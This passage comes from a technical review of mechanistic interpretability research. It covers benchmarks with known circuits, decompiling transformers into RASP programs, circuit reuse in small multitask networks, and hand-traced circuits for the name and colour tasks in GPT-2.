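Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic with *InterpBench*, a benchmark of 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a program compiled with Tracr. The last has a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had traced in GPT-2 Small, where it completes a sentence with the right one of two names. The group trained new networks to implement these circuits rather than using the compiled weights directly.

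Gupta and colleagues use activation patching to train the networks. They patch one variable in the known circuit, make the matching patch in the new network, and penalise the network if the two outputs differ. Earlier versions of this method did not patch the components that match nothing in the circuit, so those components could affect the output without penalty. Gupta and colleagues patch them too, and penalise any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of patch gave the correct result every time on held-out inputs.

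The weights of these networks are much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's are. The researchers also used the 16 networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons had not settled which of the two was better. One gradient-based method did badly, but a refined version of it came close to ACDC.

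Each network in the benchmark performs a single task, so the benchmark can't show whether a method would recognise the same part in two tasks. Gupta and colleagues left out tests of feature-finding methods because a single task involves too few features to produce superposition. Training also forced the networks to contain the known circuits, so finding those circuits tests the methods but doesn't show what ordinary training produces.

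### Reading programs back out of compiled weights

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each into weights with Tracr, and trained a second transformer to recover the program from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, when given the correct beginning of the program at every step, it reproduced about 30% exactly, and 41% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original, meaning that they computed the same outputs. When it had to continue from its own output, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its programs were functionally equivalent. The headline results of over 30% exact and over 70% equivalent therefore come from two different tests.

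The gap between the two measures shows how poorly behaviour identifies a program. In one case, the decompiler wrote a function that turns negative numbers into 0 where the original took the absolute value, which makes no difference if the input is never negative. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the data, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5% were written identically.

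The result is weak evidence about trained networks. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that trained weights are dense, unlike the sparse, orderly weights of compiled networks, and their decompiler is about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles. They add that even a correct program of this length can take a person minutes to understand.

Another approach is to change the architecture so that what the model learns is easier to translate into a program. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from one such design, the Discrete Transformer. This result doesn't show whether a standard transformer would learn anything similar.

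### Rewriting a trained network as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from standard transformers trained in the standard way. Their pipeline rewrites the whole network as a program that computes the same outputs, then shortens the program as far as it can.

The rewriting uses their own dialect, D-RASP, in which positions can receive different amounts of attention, as in a real transformer. Its main idea is to separate what the residual stream adds together. At the start, the stream at position $i$ is $Et_i + Pp_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices. If $M$ is the matrix a head uses to compare queries with keys, the match between positions $i$ and $j$ splits into four terms:

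$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^{\top} M (Et_j + Pp_j) = t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}ME)t_j + t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}MP)p_j + p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}ME)t_j + p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}MP)p_j$$

Each term becomes a select operation. The rows and columns of each matrix in brackets stand for particular tokens or positions, so a person can read the matrix directly. For example, if the last matrix has its large entries where $j = i - 1$, the head attends to the previous token.

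Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for every path by which information could have arrived. The number of paths grows very quickly. A network with one layer and four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines. By the same count, GPT-2 Small would need more than $10^{32}$ lines.

Huang and colleagues prove that this rewriting is exact for any GPT-2-type transformer whose normalisation step can be replaced by a fixed linear one. Every such network can therefore be written as a program, even one that has memorised its training data, so we can't infer how orderly a network is from the existence of a program unless that program is short.

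The second stage therefore prunes the program. A trainable gate on each connection either keeps it or replaces it with a constant, and training balances matching the original network's output against keeping few connections. The pipeline prunes in rounds, so it never has to write out the full program. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a prepared library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". The researchers count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answers as the network at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. They keep the shortest successful program for each network.

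The two networks above, whose programs began at 56 lines and 16 million lines, had both learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Both programs shrank to the same three lines. These average the tokens seen so far to get each character's share, then use those shares as the scores for the answer.

### Which programs came out

One task was to copy a string in which no token occurs twice. The recovered program performs induction, and every operation in it came from the library. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had already proposed a RASP program of this kind for the task, so researchers had predicted both the parts and how they connect before anyone decompiled the network. Of the results in this line of work, this one comes closest to meeting all four conditions.

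How a transformer reverses a string can depend on the details of the task. Lindner and colleagues point out that RASP's way of computing length fails under causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in GPT-2. On "abc" the three averages would be 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the lengths 1, 2 and 3, and the opposite index 0 everywhere, so the output would be "aaa". In the version used by Huang and colleagues, the network reads a whole string without repeated tokens and then writes it backwards after a separator. The program they recovered uses what they call "anti-induction" (unrelated to the suppression heads that earlier studies gave a similar name). After writing "c", the network finds "c" in the input and fetches the token before it, whereas induction would fetch the token after it. This requires neither the length nor the opposite index, so someone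 who knew only the RASP program for reversal would have searched this network for parts that it doesn't have.

Other programs combine a general part with one specific to the task. One network learned to identify which brackets may come next in a string where brackets are nested at most four deep. Its program first averages the tokens so far, a step that could be used in many tasks and that also appears in the program for the most frequent character. It then applies an elementwise function to the result. This function is specific to the task because it allows another opening bracket only if fewer than four are still open. It also allows the string to end only if no brackets are open.

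In the recovered programs, only 34% of select operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores, and 19% of MLP operations could be replaced with library entries. The rest remained specific to the network, although a person could often still read them. In the sorting program, for instance, each number attends most strongly to the next larger one, a pattern that isn't in the library but is easy to understand from the matrix. A larger library would raise these percentages but might add entries that serve only one task. The percentages don't weight operations by importance, so they are only a rough guide to how much of the behaviour the library explains.

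### How often it worked, and for which networks

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Each network had one, two or four layers, with one, two or four heads per layer and a residual stream of 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150 to measure length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than those used in training.

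The researchers expected length generalisation to go together with decompilability because *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* conjectures that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a simple RASP program can solve. A program that matches tokens, as induction does, works at any length, while one that relies on particular positions fails on inputs longer than those seen in training.

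On the whole the results fit the conjecture. The pipeline recovered a program for 17 of the 22 tasks where a network generalised and for none of the other six. The 22 tasks were eight algorithmic tasks, all of which yielded a short program, and 14 formal languages, nine of which yielded a program. The other six were three formal languages and three algorithmic tasks: copying strings with repeated symbols, judging whether the number of 1s is even, and binary addition. The same contrast appeared between two networks that learned to count from one number to another. Both were perfect on short inputs, but one scored 99.3% on the longest inputs and the other 0%, and only the first could be decompiled.

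These figures overstate how often ordinary training gives a readable network, because the researchers tried 108 combinations of size and training settings for each task and reported on the network that generalised best. When they fixed the settings and trained ten networks from different random starting points on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, they obtained programs for 56 of the 80 networks. They obtained programs for all ten networks trained to find the most frequent character, but for only one of the ten trained to count. On some tasks, the ten networks yielded as many as four distinct programs. A later section discusses what it means for one behaviour to have several valid algorithms.

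The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. When a network that does not generalise cannot be decompiled, Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the network, which probably runs on heuristics. For some tasks there is a simpler explanation. The best network for addition answered only 50.0% of inputs correctly even at the lengths it was trained on, so it had no working algorithm to recover.

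The five formal languages that gave no program even though their networks scored 100% at every length are harder to explain. In these cases, replacing the normalisation step with a linear one changed the network's behaviour too much. For one of the five, theory suggests that the relevant kind of RASP cannot express the language at all. But another is bracket nesting to a depth of three, and the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. It seems unlikely that only the depth-three network lacks a short program, so this failure may well lie with the method.

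Decompilation is also less closely linked to length generalisation than it appears from the totals. Six networks were nearly perfect at training lengths but failed on the longest inputs. For three of them, the researchers found a program when they required it to match the network only at training lengths. On another task, they decompiled two of ten networks, although none of the ten generalised.

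### From a matching program to the network's own algorithm

A decompiled program is better evidence about a network than a RASP program written by hand for the task, because Huang and colleagues derive it from the network's weights and test each simplification by its effect on the output. The programs for the successful networks match those networks' outputs on about 95% of inputs on average, so they miss little of the networks' behaviour.

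Some doubt remains because the simplification also involves training. The constants that replace the removed connections, the linear normalisation and the split MLP functions are all fitted to reproduce the original output. A fitted replacement could compute the right answer in a slightly different way, as the compressed sorting network did when it changed the encoding of its target positions. One could check this directly by patching a variable in the program and the corresponding activations in the original network, then seeing whether the outputs change in the same way. Gupta and colleagues use that comparison to build their networks, and it would work equally well for examining a trained one.

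The step to natural language is much larger. Language models usually choose among many plausible continuations, and their components often raise or lower the probability of several tokens at once. The original RASP cannot express this, but D-RASP can, because its programs end by giving a score to each possible next token. Vocabulary size is another obstacle. The tasks with the largest vocabularies have 150 ordinary tokens, so a matrix comparing every token with every other has 22,500 entries. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix would have roughly 2.5 billion entries, and nobody could read it unless most of it followed a simple rule.

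Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because it has to absorb so much grammar and world knowledge. They think it plausible that language models contain small programs for particular algorithmic tasks, and cite induction heads as a sign of this. Their own experiments can't confirm it, because each network learned only one task. Averaging appears in the programs for both the most frequent character and nested brackets, but those programs came from separate networks. Training produced the same operation twice, whereas a primitive in a language model would have to be one component that serves both tasks.

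## Small networks trained on tasks built from known operations

Researchers have trained a single network on several operations and on combinations of them to see whether one component can come to serve several tasks. They designed the tasks, so they know which operations the tasks consist of, but training determines how the network carries them out.

### Ten string operations in one network

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings. Its six encoder layers read the input, and its six decoder layers write the output one token at a time. Six of the ten operations take a single string:

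| Operation | Output for "A B C D" |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four operations take two strings and either join them, in either order, or delete one of them. Each prompt names the operations to apply, and the roughly 83,000 training examples include nested operations. The network scored at least 94% on every single-string operation and between 83% and almost 100% on the two-string operations.

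To find the circuit for an operation, the group froze the network and learned a mask over the individual numbers that its attention and MLP blocks output. The mask replaces each activation $a_i$ with a mixture of itself and its average $\bar{a}_i$ over prompts for that operation:

$$a_i' = m_i a_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{a}_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\beta s_i)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts each $s_i$ to keep the output close to the full network's, while a penalty on the sum of the $m_i$ pushes the method to drop activations. Gradient descent can't work directly with yes-or-no choices, so the method, continuous sparsification, starts with values between 0 and 1 and moves them towards 0 or 1 by raising $\beta$. For example, $s_i = 0.05$ gives a mask value of 0.51 when $\beta$ is 1 and more than 0.999 when $\beta$ is 200. At the end, every value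 becomes exactly 0 or 1. As a check, the group ran the method on four networks compiled with Tracr, and it recovered every neuron in the known circuits.

Faithfulness here runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the circuit and the full network give identical output probabilities. Every single-string circuit scored above 0.94 on its own operation, and the two-string circuits scored between 0.90 and 0.99. The size of a circuit depends partly on the penalty. The copy circuit keeps about 13% of the activations at the setting the group used. With a weaker penalty, it keeps 30% and its faithfulness rises from 0.94 to 0.999.

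### Shared neurons without a shared job

If the larger operations contained copying as a step, their circuits should be able to copy, and several can. The repeat circuit copied correctly on 90% of prompts and the echo circuit on 83%. The copy circuit is also the smallest of the ten and lies largely inside the others, which is consistent with copying being a step in them. However, the copy circuit could not perform the larger operations. On swap prompts, it scored 0.64 for faithfulness over the whole output but only 0.01 at the positions where swapping and copying give different tokens, which means it was still copying.

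The group's method for building the circuits may partly explain why they keep performing their own operation when the prompt requests another. A neuron that records only which operation the prompt requests has nearly the same value on every copy prompt. Replacing it with its average barely changes the output on those prompts, so the penalty removes it from the circuit. When the copy circuit later receives a swap prompt, that neuron stays fixed at its average for copy prompts. A circuit found this way can therefore omit the components that choose between operations, which are the ones we would need to study to understand the wiring.

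Mondorf and colleagues also measured how many activations each pair of circuits shares. For most pairs, the shared activations made up 20–30% of the two circuits' combined activations. Two circuits that each kept a random fifth of the network would share about 11%, so this overlap is more than chance, though the chance level would be higher if the circuits tended to use the same layers. Pairs among the reverse, swap and shift circuits shared 36–42%. Yet the reverse circuit got only 1% of swap prompts and no shift prompts right, and the swap circuit got 27% of reverse prompts right. The overlap does not enable one circuit to perform another's task, so it doesn't meet the condition that a part has the same role in each task.

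### Joining two circuits

The group then joined pairs of circuits by union, which keeps every activation in either circuit. The remaining activations stay at the first circuit's averages. In the table, the brackets give each circuit's accuracy on its own, in the order named.

| Circuits joined | Better than either alone | Worse than the better one alone |
|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo 78% (6%, 0%) | copy 80% (90%, 0%) |
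| swap, repeat | reverse 56% (27%, 12%); shift 31% (7%, 1%) | repeat 0% (0%, 86%) |
| swap, reverse | shift 33% (7%, 0%) | reverse 45% (27%, 96%) |
| reverse, echo | swap 27% (1%, 8%) | echo 6% (0%, 93%) |

The first result is the most impressive, because neither circuit could echo a string alone and their union usually could. But most of the gains are partial, and some unions lose an ability that one of their circuits had. The union of the swap and repeat circuits never repeated a string correctly. The union of the shift and echo circuits gained no useful ability to repeat, reverse or swap, scoring 2% or less on each task.

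These outcomes seem hard to predict from the parts. Echo can be explained after the fact by supposing that the repeat circuit writes out the string and the reverse circuit supplies the last token again, but similar reasoning gives no obvious reason why swap and repeat should together produce reversal. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit moves the first one's activations towards a region where the network can do some other operation. A less interesting possibility is that, because the full network echoes almost perfectly, a larger piece of it might recover some of that ability whichever neurons were added. A comparison with random additions of the same size would help to distinguish these two explanations.

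A union of circuits can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the circuits are reusable. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) pruned HuBERT, a transformer trained on speech, to extract 39 circuits that each detect one English vowel or consonant. They found two such reasons when they joined the circuits. First, some circuits kept 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, and in a plain union the denser circuit dominated. Second, a weight that one circuit needs can harm another.

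Their method first rescales the circuits. If one circuit keeps 2% of a weight matrix and another keeps 18%, the geometric mean is 6%, so the method multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 1/3. It then goes through the network one matrix at a time and merges the two masks only if both circuits stay within 0.02 of their original F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy. Merging circuits in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, produced a combined classifier that identified 81.8% of vowels, compared with 82.3% for the separate circuits.

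Wei and colleagues used the merged circuits to transcribe syllables of one vowel and one consonant, though they had not pruned any of the 39 circuits for that task. The system got 64.8% right, compared with 66.0% when the circuits ran separately. They report that 99.5% of the matrices were shared between at least some phonemes. The method counts a matrix as shared if two circuits can both use the merged mask, even if they originally kept quite different weights in it, so this figure measures how much the circuits can share.

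The researchers also specified most of the connections between the parts. A separate circuit determines whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, and the system then puts the two predicted sounds into a template. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) takes a similar approach to arithmetic, extracting components for addition, multiplication and squaring from one network and connecting them to compute $a(a+b)$, either in that form or as $a^2 + ab$. The components remained useful after they were moved. Both studies show that the parts can be combined, but people chose the connections, so neither shows that a network would make them itself.

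### Networks with few connections

It would be easier to see which tasks use which neurons if each neuron had only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such networks at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then pruned the models separately for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall performance.

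This study set each ablated component to its average value over the whole training distribution, whereas the averages for the string-editing network were taken over a single task. A circuit therefore had to include whatever distinguishes its task from ordinary code, which makes it a fuller account of the behaviour.

Some of the circuits resemble known ones. One determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and comparing the result with a threshold. Huang and colleagues recovered the same averaging step from a network trained on nested brackets. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Their model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. Another circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name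 onto the value assigned to it, and a later head matches the name and fetches the value. This is essentially how induction works, except that the first head has to look back further than one token. Someone with a catalogue of known operations could have guessed this circuit, but Gao and colleagues traced it after choosing the task.

It is harder to say whether the 20 circuits share parts, because small circuits could overlap heavily or not at all. Their connections suggest that they might. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The bracket circuit uses six channels with 283 connections, only a few of which belong to the circuit. The other connections presumably serve other behaviour, and Gao and colleagues report that some nodes also take part in other tasks, especially in the more complex circuits.

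Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have one describable role across text like a model's training data. They removed a weight from an MLP block, had a language model describe where in the text the predictions changed, and checked the description on new text. Restoring the weight only where the description applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else no more than 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models passed reliably, as did about 10% in a sparse model trained on children's stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes, and a consistent role can still be narrow, such as one that concerns a handful of particular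 numbers.

### Extra components for combined tasks

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) asked more directly what a combined task adds. They trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Four tasks needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Five combined several rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" by proving the left side and then choosing it.

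Bridge nodes are the nodes in a combined task's circuit that appear in none of the matching single-rule circuits. In a sparse model, removing these nodes reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher, so the known parts evidently still worked but were not enough to do the combined task.

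This is some of the clearest evidence for structure beyond the listed parts, with two qualifications. First, when Sheng and Fu removed smaller sets of bridge nodes, the damage was not consistently more selective than when they removed similar nodes from the rest of the circuit. Second, a bridge node is defined only by its absence from the single-rule circuits. It might serve one combination, or it might belong to a general mechanism for nesting one proof step inside another, which should then be added to the catalogue as a separate part.

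Sparse and dense models may not use the same components. Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections in a dense model and a 75%-sparse one and found an overlap of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as their random baseline.

### A fact in the wrong layer

A network can have both parts a question requires and still be unable to combine them. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) showed how this happens in an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts linking 2,000 entities, such as "Ann's teacher is Ben" and "Ben's birthplace is Oslo". Two-step questions require chaining two facts, so the answer to "Ann's teacher's birthplace" is Oslo.

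The training data contained every fact individually but only some of the two-step questions. The network fitted these data within about 14,000 training steps, but by then it had answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions correctly. With about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call such a late jump from memorising to generalising grokking. However, 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step question during training. On questions that chained two of these facts, the network scored zero even after 2 million steps.

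Wang and colleagues patched activations and found that the network works in two stages. The lower layers look up the first fact, and the intermediate answer (Ben) is available by layer 5. The upper layers then use it to look up the second fact. The network can't send Ben back to the lower layers, so the second fact must also be stored in the upper ones. Training stored a fact there only if it had served as a second step. For the facts set aside, the network still worked out the intermediate answer, but only after the layers that held the second fact.

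Two further results support this explanation. Performance on these questions improved when the group made layers share weights, so that the same stored facts could be available at both stages. The group also trained a network to compare two entities, for example by age. In this task neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once. The network succeeded even with facts it had never seen in a comparison.

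Someone who had only a list of the network's operations would wrongly predict that it could answer the two-step questions, so a catalogue entry for "looking up a fact" would have to include the layers where the lookup happens. Large language models also have trouble with two-step questions, though not necessarily for the same reason.

### Why these training sets favour reuse

Wang and colleagues explain the late jump by how much the network must store. In one of their settings, there are nine two-step examples for every fact. A network that memorises everything stores ten items per fact, whereas one that chains facts stores at most two copies of each. Training penalises large weights and so gradually favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, the network generalised sooner when the proportion of two-step examples was higher, while adding more data in the same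 proportion did not have this effect.

The string-editing data should similarly favour reusing mechanisms. Ten operations give 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples, so a network soon has less to learn if it reuses a mechanism for each operation than if it learns every combination separately. Each operation is also identified by its own word in the prompt. Ordinary text seldom labels its operations, and it may contain one task so often, and so rarely combined with others, that a dedicated mechanism adds little to what the network has to learn. These experiments show that training can produce components that several operations use, but not how often it does so when the data isn't designed around a set of operations.

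Even with designed data, networks seem to need examples that combine the parts. When *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) removed every two-step example from a similar experiment, two-step accuracy stayed at zero, and adding exercises that link each entity to itself did not help. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) left out examples of one way of routing intermediate results during a model's reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model then did worse on new combinations that needed that routing. Adding back examples that used it largely restored performance, and short combinations helped more than long ones. This suggests that a network learns how to connect parts from examples, much as it learns the parts themselves, so a catalogue of parts might also need entries for ways of connecting them.

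## Circuits traced by hand and compared between two tasks

GPT-2 and later language models learned from ordinary text, which nobody designed around a set of operations. To see whether the same components serve several tasks in these models, researchers have traced the circuits for two tasks head by head and compared them.

### How GPT-2 Small chooses between two names

The best-known of these circuits completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56.

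To find which heads feed which, the group introduced path patching. Ordinary activation patching lets a change to one head spread through every later component, so it can't separate direct effects from indirect ones. Path patching limits the change to the connection between a sender head and a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, in which no name occurs twice. Store the activations from both runs.
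2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the other version. Hold the other heads at their original outputs and recompute only the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver's new output in place, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

The group started with the output logits as the receiver and worked backwards. The mechanism is easier to follow in the order the model processes the sentence.

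1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads reach nearly the same place by another route. A previous-token head has recorded at "went" that the word before it was "John", so the induction heads attend to "went". Both kinds of head write a signal that "John" has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final "to", four inhibition heads attend to the second "John", pick up this signal and write it into the queries of the name mover heads.
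3. The name movers, also at "to", now attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.

Previous-token heads and induction heads were already known, and the ones in this circuit behave as their definitions require on repeated random tokens. But the token an induction head would normally copy here is "went", which doesn't help the model choose a name. The later heads instead use the position information in the induction head's output. When Wang and colleagues altered that position in the output of the induction and duplicate token heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the inhibition heads directly. Altering the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. They did not work out how the induction heads write a position. Someone who knew about induction could therefore have predicted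 where these heads attend, but not which information in their output the rest of the circuit uses.

The full circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, including some that lower the logit of the correct name. When all other heads were set to their average outputs, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference between the two names. Those averages came from sentences with the same template, and the MLP blocks were left unchanged, so the circuit explains how the model favours one name over the other but not why it predicts a name at all.

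The 87% figure also doesn't reflect some redundancy in the model. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart. By the condition that little is left over, the circuit is a good account of the intact model but a much poorer one when heads are removed.

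### From names to colours

Merullo and colleagues looked for the same parts in a task with different content, called Colored Objects. A prompt contains, for example, a description of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. It begins with one solved example to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 Small is poor at this task, so the group used GPT-2 Medium. They first traced the circuit for the name task again in this larger model and found all the components described above.

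Tracing the colour task by path patching gave a circuit with the same outline:

| | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a repeat | the second "John" matches the first | the second "pencil" matches the first |
| Guiding the movers | inhibition heads turn attention away from "John" | content gatherer heads turn attention towards "blue" |
| Copying | mover heads raise "Mary" | mover heads raise "blue" |

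The content gatherer heads attend from the end of the prompt to the question, mainly to "pencil" and "color". When the researchers blocked that attention, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as choosing at random among three colours. Blocking the same attention in random heads from those layers did not change accuracy.

If we take the top 2% of heads at each stage, the two circuits contain 32 different heads between them and share 25, or 78%. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover head are only in the name circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the colour circuit. The circuits therefore have 29 and 28 heads, and two random sets of those sizes from GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads would share about two. The mover heads also do the same job in both tasks, since the more they attend to a name or a colour, the more they raise its logit. This is much better evidence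 for the condition on roles than the shared neurons in the string-editing network.

### The inhibition heads in the colour task

GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours on the table, but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. Inhibition heads would help if they turned attention away from the other two colours. These heads are active, but they attend to all the colours on the table and to the answer of the solved example, with no preference for the wrong colours. Their signal is therefore spread over all the options and doesn't help the mover heads choose between them. Replacing this signal with activations from another prompt improves the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, mostly attends to the first token of the prompt, where it has little effect.

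The group then forced these four heads to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they adjusted only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they adjusted only the negative mover.

The researchers had to know the wrong answers to do this, so 93.7% measures what the heads can do when they attend to the right places, not whether the model could have directed them there. The result for the negative mover is also close to what one would expect from a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because they work mainly through other heads. After the adjustment, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as one would expect from the name circuit.

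The inhibition heads are therefore a reusable part, but they are connected wrongly in the colour task. This supports the idea of general parts, but it also shows that a list of parts can predict little. A researcher with the list from the name task would have expected these heads to suppress black and yellow and the model to do well. To predict the failure, the researcher would have needed to know what information reaches the heads and when.

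Merullo and colleagues suspect that the inhibition heads may act before the model has fully identified which object the question is about, because the content gatherers are mostly in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. The small network trained on invented facts also computed its intermediate answer too late.

### Dissimilar tasks and larger models

The high overlap comes from two tasks that the researchers had reason to think were alike. They knew the colour task from earlier work and had noticed that it requires a similar strategy of selecting one answer from a list.

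They contrast this with the greater-than task, in which the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Using other researchers' account of GPT-2 Small, they found that the circuit for this task shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the name circuit. They then traced the task in GPT-2 Medium, where half of the circuit's 18 components are MLP blocks. Three of the 18 also belong to the name circuit and four to the colour circuit. Either overlap would be below 10% if it were calculated like the 78%, as a share of all the components in the two circuits combined.

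The group also traced how the model completes "The capital of France is". Of the seven heads that write the answer, four are also mover heads in both the name and colour tasks. Here they attend to "France" but raise the logit of "Paris", so a catalogue entry that described them as copying the token they attend to would predict the wrong word. They rely on early MLP blocks, which add information to the residual stream at "France" before the heads read it. If that information includes the capital, the heads may still be copying, but from the residual stream rather than the text.

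In larger versions of GPT-2, the most important heads for names and colours overlap less. The top tens for the two tasks share five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the top ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL behave the same way on colours, four as movers and one as a negative mover, although other heads matter more there. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model with more heads has more ways to carry out the same steps. If so, the kinds of part may carry over to larger models better than the overlap in individual heads.

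Researchers traced most circuits of this sort in models that were already small and old at the time. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its largest version, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion parameters. The comparison in GPT-2 XL covers only the heads that write directly to the output, so it does not show whether the guiding step works the same way in that model.

### Numbers and months

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) uses tasks that resemble each other much more closely. GPT-2 Small had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months, with other words in between. In one prompt, three people are born in February, March and April, and the model has to give a fourth person's birth month.

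The group found several heads that matter for all three sequences. The table shows how much performance fell when they removed each head from the combined circuit. A label such as 4.4 gives the head's layer and its number within that layer.

| Head | Proposed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | links tokens of the same type | 28% | 19% | – |
| 4.4 | links adjacent members of a sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
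| 7.11 | brings recent members to the last position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | attends to the latest member | 35% | 28% | 43% |

MLP block 9 (counting from zero) is then mainly responsible for finding the next member of the sequence, and removing it reduced performance by more than 90% on every task. The researchers proposed roles for the heads based largely on where they attend. In one check, they mixed months in their usual order with numerals in random order. Head 4.4 linked the months to each other but did not link the numerals to each other, while head 1.5 did both.

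The sequences all run from 1 to 12 in different vocabularies, so they may be three versions of one task, in which case this is hardly reuse across tasks. Still, a model doesn't have to treat "four" and "April" alike, and the shared circuit is evidence that GPT-2 Small has learned what they have in common. Lan and colleagues also report that the circuit affects continuation in Spanish and some arithmetic word problems, and that they found a similar circuit in Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters.

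A catalogue of known parts might have included part of this circuit before it was traced, because other researchers had independently described successor heads, which turn an item in an ordered series into the next one. But Lan and colleagues stress that a successor head isn't enough to continue a sequence, because other parts of the model must first find the sequence and pick out its latest member.

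### Small changes to the prompt

The wiring does not seem to follow only from the parts and the general form of the task, because a small change to the prompt can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues used their account of the name circuit to find such a change. They inserted a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, so that both names occurred twice. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause.

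This prediction succeeded, but the model still chose the right name more than three-quarters of the time, and the published algorithm does not explain how. Nainani and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In the most difficult of their variants, "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, so an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John". They found that for these variants the model keeps the original heads but adds connections to them, even though the question is the same and only one or two sentences are new.

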